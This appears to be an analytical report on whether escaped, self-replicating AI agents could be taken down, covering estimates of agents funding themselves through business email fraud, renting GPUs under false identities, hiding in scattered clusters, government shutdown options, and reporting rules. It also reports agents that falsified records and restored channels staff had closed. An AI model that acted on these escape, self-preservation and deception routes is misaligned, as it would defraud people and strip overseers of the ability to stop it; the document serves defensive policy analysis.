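METR's main example of how agents could earn money is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could use the money to buy computing power under false identities or through shell companies.

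To avoid shutdown, AI agents could spread their hardware over many small, hidden clusters and communicate through anonymity networks. METR thought authorities would struggle to shut down a large share of these clusters. It concluded that there was no decisive barrier to the agents growing into a population that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

Palisade estimates that renting a single data-centre GPU costs up to $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. At that price, $100 million would rent about 5,700 GPUs for a year, enough to run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each. Alternatively, it would rent about 700 eight-GPU servers, though servers that can hold K3.1 Pro cost more. Each copy of a model can serve several agents.

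But showing that an outcome is possible is much weaker than showing that it is likely. The agents would have to take business from experienced criminals, get the money out before banks froze it, and keep succeeding after companies and police had noticed them. METR's 5% illustrates scale, and no experiment has tested whether agents could reach it.

Later evidence supports parts of the analysis. Replication scores have risen sharply, and OpenAI's agents organised themselves in larger numbers than any earlier test had shown. METR's 2026 risk report covers agents hidden inside AI companies, so it doesn't revise the 2024 estimates of what agents could earn or rent outside those companies.

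### What would hold the agent back

Several constraints count against a large population, but researchers have measured only parts of them.

| Constraint | What people have measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce GPUs | How much memory each model needs | How many GPUs an agent could hold without anyone noticing |
| Conspicuous spending | Rental prices | How much an agent could earn or steal each month |
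| Conspicuous traffic | The size of the weights and the time Palisade's copies took | How often real companies would notice the transfer |
| Upkeep | Success rates on simulated persistence tasks | How long copies last when someone is removing them |
| Better-resourced defenders | Differences between models on benchmarks | Whether those differences decide a real contest |

Governments have tried hard to restrict access to advanced GPUs, with mixed success. US export rules ban sales of Nvidia's B300 to China, but *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are genuine, a well-known company with a bank account and lawyers got around the ban. An agent with a false identity would find that harder. Huawei is another possible supplier,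 and has announced that its own systems can run K3.1 Pro.

The leading models are so large that they are hard to move or run unnoticed. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, K3.1 Pro's weights take about three hours to transfer, compared with 16 minutes for the larger of the Qwen models Palisade tested. Even at $2 an hour for each GPU, an eight-GPU server would cost $384 a day, so a small company that missed the transfer would probably still notice the bill.

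People probably underestimate how hard it is to keep copies running, because tests such as Palisade's ended before any copy had to pay its next bill or move to a new host.

An escaped agent's model also goes out of date. Defenders can use the newest proprietary models, which an agent running on published weights cannot copy, and they can run them on far more hardware. This advantage may last only a few months at a time, because the agent can download the next open model when it comes out. A better model helps defenders only if they are allowed to use it to respond to an attack, and Hugging Face's investigators were not allowed to at first.

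The need for GPUs seems the firmest of these constraints, because it follows from the size of the files and the speed of memory. It limits the number of capable copies but does little to prevent a few dozen from surviving.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut off electricity to a building, even if defenders knew an agent was running there. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

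Cutting a data centre off from the grid might not shut it down. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connections. Colgan and colleagues call the grid a weak backstop at best. They consider a power shutdown most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials have identified. If an agent is scattered over disposable machines, officials won't have identified all the hardware it runs on.

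The data centre's owner can switch off just the machines the agent is using. This is better than cutting power to the building, which would also stop everyone else's machines.

### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, considers a much more extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. No agent today comes close to this. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

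**AI that hunts the agent.** Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread through networks and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, and a hunter/killer AI that would find and destroy the rogue AI's copies. This option is the most targeted and would do the least damage if it worked, but it is speculative, and the hunters could themselves get out of control.

Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent for a hunter AI. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix, but its search for machines to repair generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A hunter AI would also have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and its target, unlike Blaster, could resist removal.

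A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the messages that networks exchange to route traffic, disrupting DNS, or physically disconnecting cables and other equipment. Any of these could slow the agent's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer thinks a shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes and no single owner.

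Copies that are already running would keep running, and those that know each other's IP addresses don't need DNS to communicate. Hospitals, banks and shops would lose services they depend on, and defenders would lose their own means of coordinating. Disconnecting one company or one region would do less damage, but would help only if most of the copies were there.

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth. Data centres may have similar protection, so the pulse could fail to disable them while wrecking the electricity grid around them.

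The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area, roughly 100,000 square kilometres for each detonation. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

(150 million km² × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate. Vermeer says the option could still be viable if the AI threatened humanity's existence and several doubtful assumptions all held. One is that the pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it, which nobody could know beforehand.

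Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan in advance and focus on prevention. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating one network, so the paper's conclusion is not evidence against them.

### Exercises and plans

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, rehearsed a loss of control at a leading AI company in April and June 2025. It found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI took a week to discover that it was responsible, which supports this finding.

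IST has since developed a warning scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). An incident reaches Level 2 when several warning signs of the same kind appear and the behaviour has moved from testing into real systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the Hugging Face attack at Level 2, along with incidents involving Anthropic's models. In all of them, somebody had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. A developer can fix these conditions, so the exercises and incidents so far mostly test case (a).

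RAND has rehearsed a scenario closer to an agent that no one can switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response to the president.

Exercises like these can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not how likely the scenario is. Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack, which they expected within six to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that American cybersecurity debates have followed the same pattern for 30 years, in which people treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Lawson's objection is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but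 a cheap rehearsal can be worthwhile even for an unlikely event.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes matching the response to the type of incident. If control slips away by accident, for example because many agents interact faster than people can supervise, automatic circuit breakers should stop the activity, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a crash. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, officials should escalate in stages:

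- Class 0: closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using AI against the agent.
- Class 1: dividing or shutting down networks, denying the agent computing power and coordinating internationally.
- Class 2: shutting down power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Responders would have to eliminate the threat before lifting any containment measures. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and return when restrictions ended. If the agent's weights have been published, this problem is permanent, because somebody can always download them and start the agent again.

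Responders may find it hard to tell an accident from resistance early on. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, but they also falsified records and replaced the channels that staff closed. A responder who waited to decide which it was would have wasted time. Limits on new machines and outgoing traffic make sense in either case, so providers could prepare them now.

### Who has to report, and who can give orders?

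California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone might not qualify, even though a warning would help defenders most at that stage.

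The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice gives them two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another system. For stolen weights, the code is much better than California's rule.

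Even five days could be too slow. If the population doubles every 2.8 days, as in the earlier example, the number of copies would grow about 3.5-fold in five days and more than 40-fold in 15. The developer also has to find out about the attack, and a company that published its weights may learn about it from the news because it receives no requests from the copies.

No authority can order a shutdown everywhere. A US court can give orders to companies within its jurisdiction, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A recall would stop the developer from offering the model but would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

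Police can ask another country to preserve evidence quickly through the 24-hour contact network set up under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. Europol and Eurojust help countries act on the same day, as they did against botnets. In each case, the country where the machines are decides whether to cooperate. The UN Security Council could in principle bind every country, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. Gruetzemacher accepts that stopping a worldwide incident would take either international coordination or a violation of other countries' sovereignty.

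### Would takedown be enough?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thought it far more serious than any previously public misbehaviour by AI agents. In August 2026 she wrote that leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. She thought the operation could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it, until it controlled the company. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes her as adding that governments and militaries might by then depend on the same systems.

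The agents in this scenario never leave the developer's servers. The off switch would still work, but the people responsible for it would not know they needed to use it, or would depend on the agents too heavily to shut them down. Better takedowns of rented machines would not prevent this.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he imagines an agent that moves to hardware outside the company, where it either pays its own costs or runs unnoticed at someone else's expense. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he said.

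Security specialists are often less alarmed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, told the same reporter that the Hugging Face attack showed negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that no security engineer would have let OpenAI's system run. But even if carelessness let the agents out, an escaped agent would be just as hard to remove.

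Steckler objects that rogue AI is very unlikely to go on to overthrow governments by military force, and he wants policymakers to concentrate on smaller, more immediate dangers. He could be right about this even if a few hundred copies of an agent kept committing fraud for years.

The argument that takedown would suffice rests on the agent's need for GPUs, which somebody notices or pays for every day. Each copy has to keep earning, connecting and renting, which gives defenders repeated chances to find it. Defenders would need to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, using better models and the help of a fairly small number of GPU companies. They could miss some copies, because a few survivors on slow hardware would be only a nuisance.

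Skeptics can also point out that the agent gets repeated chances. It needs only one host that ignores complaints, and anyone who has the weights can start it again after a successful takedown. The agent may be able to change its methods within a day, while a foreign court order can take months. Human accomplices could help it past identity checks. Defenders may also never learn how many copies they missed, since a dormant copy uses no GPU and sends no traffic.

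The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Taking down agents that run today's open models would probably not eradicate them, but it would probably keep their numbers low enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the hardware is expensive and the agents are still poor at surviving without help. That judgement would change if a model that fits on one cheap GPU could earn a reliable income, or if several large GPU companies refused to act on reports.

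Whether anyone can switch the agent off also depends on how fast it copies itself while someone is trying to stop it. Researchers could measure this safely by repeating Palisade's chain on a closed network while a second team looked for copies and deleted them, and recording how long each copy lasted. They could then give the agents a budget and charge them for every hour of GPU time. Testing whether hosting companies in several countries would act on the same day would take a different kind of exercise, one that included the companies.
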